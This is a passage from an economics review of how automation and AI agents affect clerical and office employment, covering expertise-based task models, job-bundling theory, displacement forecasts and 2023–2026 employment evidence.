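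The model explains accounting clerks' better pay more convincingly than the loss of half a million jobs. The 2026 essay attributes falling employment in such jobs to a smaller pool of qualified workers. In the example, however, 30% of workers can do accounting work both before and after the change, because tracing errors was always the hardest part. In the formal model, too, the number of workers in a job that still needs expertise stays constant, and falls only relative to jobs that have opened up to everyone. The pool would shrink only if employers also raised the standard, for instance by adding a task at level 80. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the model uses a job's hardest task while their data measure the average, but they do not resolve the difference.

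### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the argument on other occupations without relying on anyone's opinion of each job, Autor and Thompson measured expertise using the words in official task descriptions. Specialists invent words for things they discuss often and other people rarely mention. Economists, for example, use "elasticity" in place of a long phrase, but people outside the field might not understand it. A description full of uncommon words that belong to one subject therefore probably describes expert work.

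The measure starts from an index of 140,000 words in American educational texts:

Index = 10 × (log10 *U* + 4)

*U* is how often a word appears per million words, adjusted downwards if it appears in only a few subjects. On the index, "color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which means "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer. Subtracting the index from 100 gives a score that rises with expertise. The researchers averaged this score over the words in each task, then over the tasks in each occupation. They also adjusted the scores using a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know, so that an uncommon but simple word such as "mop" would not count as highly expert.

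The measure predicts pay well. Occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 log points more in 2018. But some individual scores are odd. Putting a pass or fail sticker on an inspected car scores 2.4 standard deviations above the average occupation, while managing in-house communication courses scores 3.9 below it. Among managers, higher measured expertise goes with slightly lower pay, probably because descriptions of executive work use vague, common phrases such as "improve efficiency".

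The researchers next identified which tasks each occupation had gained or lost. The 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 O*NET database rarely use the same wording, so the researchers used a language model to convert each description into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as retained if it had a close enough counterpart in the same occupation in 2018, and as removed if it did not. Tasks that appeared only in 2018 counted as added. They set the cut-off for closeness after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

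An occupation's expertise can then change in two ways:

- **Through removal:** the average expertise of the retained tasks minus the average of all the 1977 tasks.
- **Through addition:** the average of all the 2018 tasks minus the average of those retained.

File clerks lost 13% of their tasks, including operating a keypunch. The lost tasks required relatively little expertise, so removing them raised the job's average expertise by 0.23 standard deviations. The added tasks, such as entering file numbers into a computer, required even less and lowered the average by 0.28. By this measure, the expertise of filing barely changed over four decades of computerization.

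### Pay and employment in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson compared these changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. The table gives the approximate effect of each kind of change among occupations in the same broad group, holding the other kind constant.

| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
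| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

Jobs and pay tended to rise in occupations that gained tasks, as if employers wanted more of their work. In occupations that came to require more expertise, pay tended to rise and the number of jobs to fall, as happened to accounting clerks. The link between expertise and fewer jobs comes mainly from tasks that disappeared. The estimate for the expertise of new tasks was too imprecise to show much.

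These are averages, and they explain little of the difference between occupations. Changes in expertise alone account for about 2% of the variation in employment growth. Adding them to a calculation that already includes task numbers and broad occupational groups raises the share explained from 42.4% to 43.5%.

File clerks show how far off a forecast for one occupation could be. On net, they lost about 8% of their tasks, with almost no change in expertise, so these estimates imply roughly 8% fewer file clerks relative to other clerical workers. Their number fell by 76% between 1980 and 2025, while the total number of clerical workers rose slightly.

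Rising expertise is a somewhat better explanation for the decline in clerical work as a whole. Expertise rose by 0.12 standard deviations in clerical occupations between 1980 and 2018, compared with 0.03 for all workers. Based on the paper's estimate without controls, this difference implies about 6% fewer clerical jobs relative to the average. Clerical work's share of employment fell by about 23% in the paper's data, so rising expertise might account for about a quarter of the decline. This calculation is rough and assumes the relationship between expertise and employment is causal.

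To get closer to a cause, Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which computers were likely to take over whatever else was happening in an occupation. GPT-4.1 classified half of the 1977 tasks as routine, but only a third of those in 2018. They calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if all its routine tasks vanished, and found that it would fall in 127 occupations and rise in 173. Relative pay moved in the same direction as the predicted change in expertise.

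The employment half of this test is much weaker. Across all 300 occupations, the predicted change in expertise had no detectable relationship with the number of jobs. A strong relationship appeared only after the researchers dropped four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators and office machine operators. They had already left out typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because GPT-4.1 classified all of their tasks as routine, which left none to average. The test therefore provides the least evidence about some of the clerks who lost the most work to machines.

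Autor and Thompson say the four dropped occupations do not fit their model, which assumes that some human work always remains. That explanation is reasonable for telephone operators, but a forecaster in 1980 would not have known which occupations to drop.

Another way of matching tasks gives a different result for pay. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, used the same two sources of task descriptions but had a language model judge whether differently worded tasks were the same. They point out that "Counts bananas" and "Counts or weighs and bundles items" have a low similarity score, although the second covers the first. In their data, the numbers of tasks an occupation gained and lost had almost no relationship with its pay. Whether other occupations did the same tasks mattered more. Pay grew faster in occupations that became more distinctive,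 even after adjusting for workers' age, education, sex and race.

Their result casts doubt on the claimed effect of the number of tasks on pay, but they did not test expertise or employment. It also suggests another reason for the inventory clerks' lower pay. People in many jobs can count and shelve boxes, so an employer can replace an inventory clerk more easily once the job no longer includes pricing.

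Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026), whose work *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reviews, studied recent automation using hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries. They found that automation predicted stagnant wages and job losses only when it lowered the expertise an occupation needed. Autor and Thompson would expect lower wages in that case, but more jobs. Timing may partly explain the difference, because employers can cut advertisements within months, while new workers may take years to enter an occupation. Lower wages may also have failed to increase demand enough to create the extra jobs.

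### Did employers need fewer accounting clerks?

Autor and Thompson concede that demand could also explain the fall in accounting clerks' employment. Their model assumes that when an occupation becomes more productive, customers buy enough extra output to keep its workers busy. But a firm needs only so many reconciled accounts. If cheaper accounting brought in no extra work, a 32% labour saving would explain the whole fall. If the price elasticity, *e*, was 0.5 and nothing else affected demand, the saving would have to be about 53% to explain it.

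Falling demand would not raise pay by itself, but average pay could still rise if employers kept their best-paid clerks. If half of 100 clerks earn $10 an hour and half earn $16, the average is $13. If software makes 32 of the lower-paid clerks unnecessary, the average for the rest is $14.41, an 11% increase, although nobody has had a raise.

This is well short of the 39% increase in the data, so either selection must have been stronger than in the example, or the remaining clerks must also have been paid more for the same skills. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who did each job from changes in what it paid. They found signs of both, but their estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed.

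The general rise in education also makes a shortage of qualified clerks less likely. The model holds the supply of expertise fixed, but the share of American workers with a degree was about 20% in 1980 and then rose by about four percentage points a decade. Although a degree is not the same as skill in accounting, more people could probably have learned to reconcile accounts in 2018 than in 1980.

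The employment and pay totals fit either a shortage of qualified people or saturated demand. Evidence on vacancies would help to decide between them, because employers should have struggled to fill accounting posts if too few people were qualified, but should have had plenty of applicants and fewer posts to offer if demand was saturated. Saturated demand seems the more likely cause of most of the fall in jobs, while the change in tasks helps to explain why the remaining jobs paid better.

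The argument that the supply of workers grew is stronger for inventory clerks, because their pay fell while employment nearly tripled. Growth in warehousing and online shopping probably created many of the jobs, but without easier entry to the occupation, it should have pushed pay up.

### Do the bundles hold?

The model depends on the assumption that workers must do all the remaining tasks themselves. Some tasks seem hard to separate. Autor and Thompson give the example of professionals who file their own travel expenses, because only the traveller knows the reason for each cost.

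Firms have often divided the tasks of one clerical job among different workers, as when they split bookkeeping between machine operators and accountants. If an office already employs one person to post entries and another to trace errors, software that does the posting eliminates the first job rather than making it more expert.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this difference. In a weak bundle, an employer can cheaply give one task to a machine and leave the worker with a narrower job. Demand for workers then drops if customers do not buy much more when the price falls. In a strong bundle, the employer cannot reassign the tasks separately, so the machine improves the worker's performance but the worker keeps the job.

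A bundle of tasks is strong partly because handing work from one person to another costs money. Suppose an accountant earns $30 an hour and a clerk earns $18. Posting the day's entries takes four hours, and if the clerk does it, the accountant spends an hour explaining and checking the work. Using the clerk saves 4 × $12, or $48, and costs $30, so the firm employs a clerk. New software then cuts the posting to one hour. Using the clerk would now save only $12 and still cost $30, so the accountant does the posting, and the clerk loses the whole task even though it still takes a person an hour a day.

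If the software also cuts the explaining and checking to 15 minutes, they cost $7.50, and employing a clerk for the task is worthwhile again. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) analyses this trade-off and finds that AI can merge jobs by making tasks shorter and simpler, which favours giving them all to one worker, or split jobs by making hand-offs easier.

Gans (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*. Automation tends to split a job when anyone can use the machine through a standard interface, and can widen the job when running the machine requires knowledge of the surrounding work. In some cases, a protected senior job survives while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. Similarly, typists lost work when managers began typing their own letters, although this did not depend on anyone protecting the managers'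 jobs.

These models show what could happen to job boundaries, but there is little direct evidence yet of what AI is doing to them. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) found few studies of how AI changes the combination of tasks within real projects.

Employers are also likely to split up a job when a machine can do most of its tasks. In the earlier example, a machine at level 70 could also trace errors, leaving the accounting clerk only the post to open. An office would then give that task to a receptionist and stop hiring accounting clerks, whereas the model predicts that pay for the job would fall and people would crowd into it.

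Inventory clerks avoided this because counting and shelving goods still filled their working day after computers took over the records. Although they are classified as clerks, much of their remaining work was physical. Typists and file clerks had no comparable work to turn to, and neither do many people who do their whole job at a computer. The growth in the number of inventory clerks is therefore a poor guide to what happens to such jobs when machines take over the expert tasks.

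The physical work may not protect inventory clerks for much longer. Amazon's systems had taken much of the thinking out of warehouse jobs, and the company now plans to replace more than half a million of those jobs with robots over the coming decades. Autor and Thompson expect the remaining jobs to become more technical, better paid and scarcer, as accounting clerk jobs did after 1980.

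## How displacement by AI agents is forecast

Some accounting clerks kept their jobs and earned more because computers left them difficult tasks. Some forecasters expect AI agents to leave office workers with much less work. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, argue that earlier forecasters assumed machines would take over one task at a time while a person coordinated the work. An agent can receive a goal, choose its tools, check its own output and deliver finished work. An employer might therefore eliminate the whole job and keep a small team to handle exceptions.

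The forecast covers 236 occupations in finance, law, health care, sales and clerical work. It spans five American technology centres from 2025 to 2030 and includes enough detail for readers to recalculate many of the results.

### One forecast from inputs to output

Each occupation gets a score between 0 and 1:

Score = adoption × the sum, over all tasks, of (weight × capability × coverage)

The 4,577 task descriptions come from the government's O*NET database. A task's weight comes from ratings of its importance and relevance, scaled so that the weights in each occupation add up to 1.

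Gupta and Kumar estimated capability, or how well AI can do a task, without testing agents on the tasks themselves. They gave AI a mark for each of the 52 abilities that O*NET rates for every occupation, based mostly on published test results. Written comprehension got 0.95, mathematical reasoning 0.75 and manual dexterity 0.10. They then averaged the marks for each job, weighting each ability by how much the job needs it, and adjusted the result for the wording of the task.

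Coverage is the extent to which an agent could finish the task without handing it to a person. It starts at 1 and falls by 25% if the task's description contains a word such as "negotiate". Words about legal responsibility reduce it by 30%, physical presence by 40%, and emergencies or unusual cases by 20%. The word list misses many tasks, since it flagged only 14% of them, whereas a longer list with words such as "consult" and "approve" flagged 25%.

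Adoption follows an S-shaped curve:

Adoption = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*0)))

*L* is the ceiling on adoption, *t*0 is the date when adoption reaches half that ceiling, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. For San Francisco, *L* is 0.92, *t*0 is early 2024 and *k* is 0.85. With these values, adoption is 60% at the start of 2025, 84% in 2027 and 91% in 2030.

Credit analysts share the highest score. None of their tasks contains a penalty word, and the published scores imply an average capability of about 0.515. Multiplying that by adoption gives scores of 0.31 in 2025, 0.43 in 2027 and 0.47 in 2030. The whole increase comes from the adoption curve, because the forecast holds AI's abilities fixed.

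A score of 0.35 counts as moderate risk and 0.65 as high risk. In San Francisco, 78% of clerical occupations are forecast to pass 0.35 by 2027, and 93% of all 236 occupations by 2030, but none reaches 0.65. Gupta and Kumar interpret this as broad but limited pressure on jobs. However, credit analysts would score only 0.515 even if every employer used agents, so the scoring method prevents any occupation from being rated high risk.

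The threshold also exaggerates the differences between cities. By 2027, 71% of occupations pass it in San Francisco and none do in Seattle. Seattle's assumed adoption is 66%, which gives credit analysts a score of 0.34, just short of moderate risk.

The ranking is odd in places. Judges score 0.43 in San Francisco in 2027, slightly above bookkeeping clerks at 0.41. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their model leaves out judges' constitutional protections.

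Set beside the forecasting formula, the forecast has two gaps:

| Step | What the agent forecast uses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| List of tasks | O*NET descriptions | Measured |
| Exposure, *s* | Importance, capability and coverage | Importance measured, the rest largely judged |
| Labour saving, *g* | No separate figure | Missing |
| Diffusion, *d* | An adoption curve for each city | Assumed, with rough checks against surveys |
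| Volume of work, *V* | No figure | Missing |
| Change in jobs | 10%, 20% or 30% of workers in exposed occupations | Assumed |

The scores are hard to interpret because they leave out how much labour agents would save on each task. If agents removed all the labour from the tasks they could do, bookkeeping clerks' score of 0.41 would mean 41% less labour per unit of work, and offices would need 69% more bookkeeping to keep every clerk employed. If agents only halved the time those tasks took, labour per unit would fall by about 20%, and 26% more bookkeeping would be enough. In 1984, Roessner's team included estimates of both labour savings and workload growth.

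Gupta and Kumar rely on assumptions to convert scores into job losses. About 580,000 people in the San Francisco area work in administrative, financial and legal occupations whose scores pass 0.35 by 2027. Gupta and Kumar assume that 10% to 30% of them, or 58,000 to 174,000 people, would lose their roles within three years, though they say that agents have no precedent from which to estimate this share. They also assume that new roles, such as reviewing agents' work, would replace 50% to 80% of the lost jobs. The net loss would be 12,000 to 87,000 jobs, or 2% to 15% of the 580,000.

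The adoption curve is almost as uncertain. Surveys of businesses' use of all kinds of AI imply a *k* of 0.25, and the share of job advertisements that mention AI implies 0.13. One projection of how quickly software companies will add agents to their products implies about 2.1. Gupta and Kumar chose 0.85 and then tried two alternatives:

| Steepness *k* in San Francisco | Occupations at moderate risk, 2027 | Occupations at moderate risk, 2030 |
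|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.5% | 69.9% |
| 0.85 | 70.8% | 93.2% |
| 1.20 | 87.3% | 94.1% |

They say this range includes the job-advertisement figure, but 0.40 is about three times as high. At 0.25, the top score in 2027 would be 0.32 and no occupation would be at moderate risk. Agents may well spread faster than earlier kinds of AI, but the result for 2027 depends almost entirely on how much faster. The scores have a mixed record as predictors so far. Across all occupations, they had almost no correlation with changes in employment between 2023 and 2024, although sales occupations with higher scores tended to do worse. By the second quarter of 2025, employment had fallen by 0.6% over the year in high-scoring industries and grown by 3.6% in health care, but Gupta and Kumar note that interest rates and the recovery from the pandemic also affected those industries.

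### How measurement changes who is exposed

Weighting tasks by importance can mislead, because employers save working time. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much time workers spend on nearly 18,000 tasks. O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes, so the researchers had a language model compare every pair of tasks in an occupation and judge which takes longer. They ranked the tasks from its answers, then calculated durations that fitted as much of the ranking as possible and added up to a seven-hour day. Small groups of workers in five occupations produced moderately similar rankings.

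Time weights can move a score a long way in either direction:

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Weighting by time also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that dropped out were clerical or customer service jobs, including bookkeeping clerks and insurance claims clerks. Their replacements included actuaries, economists and credit analysts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that AI can easily update a record or answer a routine question, but that such tasks take up little of a clerk's day.

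This may understate clerical exposure, because the method treats any task done hourly or more often as happening seven times a day. A clerk who spends five minutes on each of 60 claims works on them for five hours, but the calculation includes only seven claims, or 35 minutes.

Scores depend even more on how they treat software that offices do not yet have. The 2023 rubric of Eloundou and co-authors usually gives half credit to tasks that need it. Mouchel and colleagues varied that credit and counted the American workers, in millions, whose occupations scored above 0.5:

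| Credit | 2023 score | Newer index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 45.0 |

Under the 2023 rubric, the share of workers rated highly exposed rises from about 4% to 57% with no change in what AI can do. The newer index assumes an agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own account, but cannot reach the company's internal systems. It scores office and administrative support much lower than the 2023 rubric does.

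The history of insurance suggests that forecasters should not fully count tasks that AI agents could do only through connections nobody has built. Franklin Life, for example, had to merge 12 files into two before its computer could run most of its policy work.

In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measured what people already do with AI. They count a task as covered if the 2023 score rates it as feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A task counts in full if people hand it over to Claude completely, and half if they do it together with Claude. They then average the tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

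In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. The theoretical figure for office and administrative work was 90%, so a forecaster who assumed that AI would be used wherever it could be would expect almost every clerical task to change at once. Coverage was high in a few jobs, at 75% for computer programmers and 67% for data entry keyers. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checking slow adoption elsewhere.

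Observed use can understate how much AI is used because it leaves out other companies' models. It can also overstate how widely AI has spread. A task counts once it has 100 observations, which Mouchel and colleagues put at about 0.0025% of the traffic, even if most people who do that task never use AI. Coverage of 67% therefore does not mean that AI does 67% of data entry. In 1963, counts of insurers with computers could overstate the spread of computing in the same way.

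Observed use agrees better with official projections than the 2023 score does. For each additional 10 percentage points of coverage, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects an occupation to grow by 0.6 points less between 2024 and 2034. The 2023 score has no such relationship with projected growth. The projections are themselves forecasts, so this agreement doesn't show that observed use predicts actual employment.

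### What the headline forecasts claim

The best-known forecasts give a number and a date but explain few of the steps that would lead to the outcome. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Amodei's forecast period ends in May 2030 and Suleyman's in August 2027. Suleyman's forecast concerns tasks, so it does not imply a particular number of lost jobs.

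If the volume of work stays constant, the number of jobs halves when the product of exposure (*s*), labour saving (*g*) and diffusion (*d*) reaches 0.5. Values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 would be just enough. Halving the number of jobs in five years means cutting it by about 13% a year. The number of secretaries fell by 2.5% a year between 2004 and 2024, and the number of full-time bank tellers fell by almost 6% a year between 2010 and 2022.

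Turnover would not prevent entry-level employment from falling. If a fifth of entry-level staff left or were promoted each year, an employer that stopped hiring them would have half as many in just over three years.

Independent forecasters have mostly been more cautious. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, surveyed a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the laboratory heads' warnings about superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the same panel's answers from April and May 2026.

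One question was when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system on the market must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts, with a 25% chance by 2039, and 2047 among superforecasters.

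These dates are a poor guide to clerical job loss. The definition requires AI to excel in every office occupation, but AI could replace most clerks long before then. On the other hand, employers would have little reason to replace a clerk with a system that met the definition but cost five times as much.

### The case that agents will break the pattern

Punched-card machines and mainframes followed explicit rules, so clerks still handled letters, complaints and unusual cases. AI agents can draft letters and interpret complaints. They may also take over tasks such as tracing errors, which kept accounting clerks' work skilled after 1980.

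AI models did poorly on some tasks in recent tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But few clerks do either kind of work, so these results are little reason to think clerical jobs are safe.

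Agents' ability to carry out whole workflows is only partly new. A mainframe could also run a sequence of steps, but the insurance departments that used one shrank by 25% at most, because so much of their work was irregular. Agents can handle some of that irregular work, so they may displace more workers. The automatic telephone exchange, which did nearly all of an operator's job, may be a closer precedent.

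Errors accumulate over long workflows. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 67% of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes will produce a correct result more often.

Gupta and Kumar imagine one reviewer catching the errors of 50 bookkeeping agents, each working at 80% of human quality. If that means a fifth of the entries need redoing, and each agent does one bookkeeper's work, the reviewer would have to redo the work of ten bookkeepers.

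Agents also need less installation. Companies in the 1950s needed nearly three years to introduce a large computer, whereas an office can try an agent on the computers it already has. In a McKinsey survey that Gupta and Kumar cite, 62% of businesses were at least experimenting with agents by mid-2025, but only 23% were expanding their use. Fitting an agent into a company's routines appears to take much longer than trying one.

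The biggest difference between clerical machines and AI agents is how fast they improve. Tabulators took about 26 years to go from printing numbers to printing a full address from one card. METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's original plot, the longest horizon doubled about every four months, or grew eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found some abilities still improving exponentially.

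Even well-informed forecasters have underestimated how fast time horizons grow. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that a new model reached about 12 hours within two months. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the horizon for 80% success would reach three to four hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey had closed.

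ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the trend's doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

It is unclear how far the trend applies to office work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation from benchmarks with OpenAI's data on its own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours for September 2026, while OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes, a 133-fold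 difference. The comparison is Naam's reconstruction and concerns AI research, but it suggests that benchmarks can greatly overstate the length of task an agent can finish reliably in a workplace.

Many clerical tasks take only minutes, so an agent's ability to complete longer tasks matters mainly for linking short ones together. Reliability matters more, because no office would run its payroll on a system that succeeds half the time.

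### The case that the pattern will hold

Much of the labour that agents save could go into checking their work. Punched-card offices paid a second operator to punch or verify each record. Suppose a clerk takes 20 minutes to prepare a document, and an agent does it in seconds but gets one document in ten wrong. If checking takes eight minutes and the clerk redoes the failures, the average document takes 10 minutes of the clerk's time, a saving of 50%. If checking takes 15 minutes, the saving is only 15%.

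This protects some clerks more than others. A bookkeeping agent may need little human checking, because software can compare two sets of accounts and flag any difference, but there is no such test for a reply to a complaint. AI has also improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as Newsroom America notes of coding and mathematics.

Liability can keep a person in a job even when the technology works. The 2023 score rates authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory did not find people using Claude for it. However, this kind of legal responsibility falls mostly on professionals, and few clerical tasks require a licence. Laws also change, as they did for cheque deposits.

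The need to reorganise work slowed the adoption of earlier machines for decades. Agents still need permission to use a company's records, and someone has to correct those records when they conflict. But an agent that can work through existing screens avoids some of the rebuilding that a mainframe required. The newer exposure index reflects this. Most of the models used to produce it rate more tasks as directly exposed than the 2023 score does, even though they give less weight to future software.

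The last argument is that cheaper office work will again lead to more of it. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) suggests that greater output from AI could create more coordination and decision-making. That is plausible, but the extra work need not go to clerks. When word processors made drafts easier to produce, managers typed many of the extra drafts themselves, and AI agents could likewise produce any extra reports or invoices.

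The growth needed to protect jobs also rises steeply as machines save more labour:

| Labour saved per unit of work | Volume needed to keep employment constant |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.18 times the starting level |
| 30% | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

The volume of clerical work may have grown tenfold between 1900 and 1940, but that took forty years.

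## Employment evidence on AI and office work, 2023 to 2026

By mid-2026 AI was saving American workers little time on average. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. That saving corresponds to *s* × *g* × *d* in the forecasting formula, for the whole economy. Even at 2.2%, total employment would stay constant if the volume of work grew by just over 2%, so large national job losses would have been surprising. Researchers have found clearer signs of change among young workers and in job advertisements.

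### What the null results rule out

Most comparisons between occupations with high and low exposure to AI show no clear loss of jobs, but they are imprecise. Meng and Chen used the government's household survey to repeat two of them, one by the Budget Lab at Yale and one by the economist Bharat Chandar. They then calculated the largest job loss that each could have missed.

In their figures, an hour spent using AI saves about 0.36 hours of work. If employers converted the whole saving into job cuts, an occupation whose workers spent 10% of their time using AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. The Budget Lab comparison is consistent with a loss of up to 3.9%, and Chandar's with a loss of up to 4.5%, so employers could have cut that many jobs without either comparison detecting it. Both are also consistent with no loss. The calculation assumes that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's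 exposure, which the available surveys do not establish.

Danish records put a tighter limit on the possible effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out changes larger than 2% two years after adoption, according to Esposito and Zhang's *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026). But 2% is close to the time saving that American workers report, so a modest effect is still possible. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists two more studies, by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD, that found no distinct decline in junior hiring or rise in unemployment.

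### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence of job losses concerns workers aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the 2023 score of Eloundou and co-authors. In November 2025 they reported that employment of these workers had fallen by 16% in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. They compared groups within the same firm and month, so a company that cut all its staff equally would not affect the result.

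In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published a revision under the same title, with data through June 2026 and a simpler headline figure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The earlier 16% figure came from a different method, and the within-firm estimates have since become more sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

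The absolute loss was small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11% fall in employment among the young workers in those two groups amounts to less than 0.7% of all jobs in the sample. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

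Employers seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people. Young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI became less likely to leave them after 2022, so departures do not explain the gap. Large offices in the 1950s also protected existing clerks and filled fewer vacancies.

A general slowdown in hiring could produce part of this pattern without AI. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 leave that age group each year by turning 26, so if hiring stopped everywhere, their number would fall much faster than the number of workers in their forties. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so they depend especially on recruiting people of this age. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, which is evidence against this explanation.

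How people use AI also seems to matter. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude, and one standard deviation more of this use was associated with about 10% lower employment. Working together with Claude showed no such relationship for this age group.

The largest weakness of the payroll result is its sensitivity to education. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. The lower figure is better if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt educated young workers. But if AI is best at the formal knowledge that people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

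### Public records and earlier recessions

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mostly for education, health and public administration, and revisions to the survey's population weights may explain part of the difference.

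Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government records that cover far more employers. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, both in the fifth of industries most exposed to language models and in all other industries. They repeated the comparison for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, using the same list of exposed industries. The table shows their results for 21 states, converted to percentages.

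| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative fall for young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

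The last row takes the difference between exposed and other industries among young workers and subtracts the same difference among older workers. The result is nearly the same in all three periods, although office workers did not have AI language models in 2001 or 2008. Industries that score high on exposure evidently tend to cut young staff in a slump for reasons other than AI. In the recent period, however, there was no such recession, and older workers in exposed industries kept their jobs. The recent fall is also well outside the usual range for periods without a recession, which is −8% to +9% by the same calculation.

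The government's household survey gives weaker support. From July 2025 to September 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was almost the same as in 2022, while the number in other occupations was 8% higher. Allowing for older workers, the relative fall was 12%. When Meng and Chen gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, the fall shrank to 2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

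They also found that the share of the relative net outflow of young workers explained by weaker hiring depends on which hires are counted. That share is 62% when only people still on the payroll at the end of the quarter count as hires. When people who start and leave within the same quarter are included, it falls to 19%, and departures account for the rest. The change in employment is the same under both counts, so it would be risky to describe the whole gap as a hiring freeze.

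### Measuring exposure to agents from share prices

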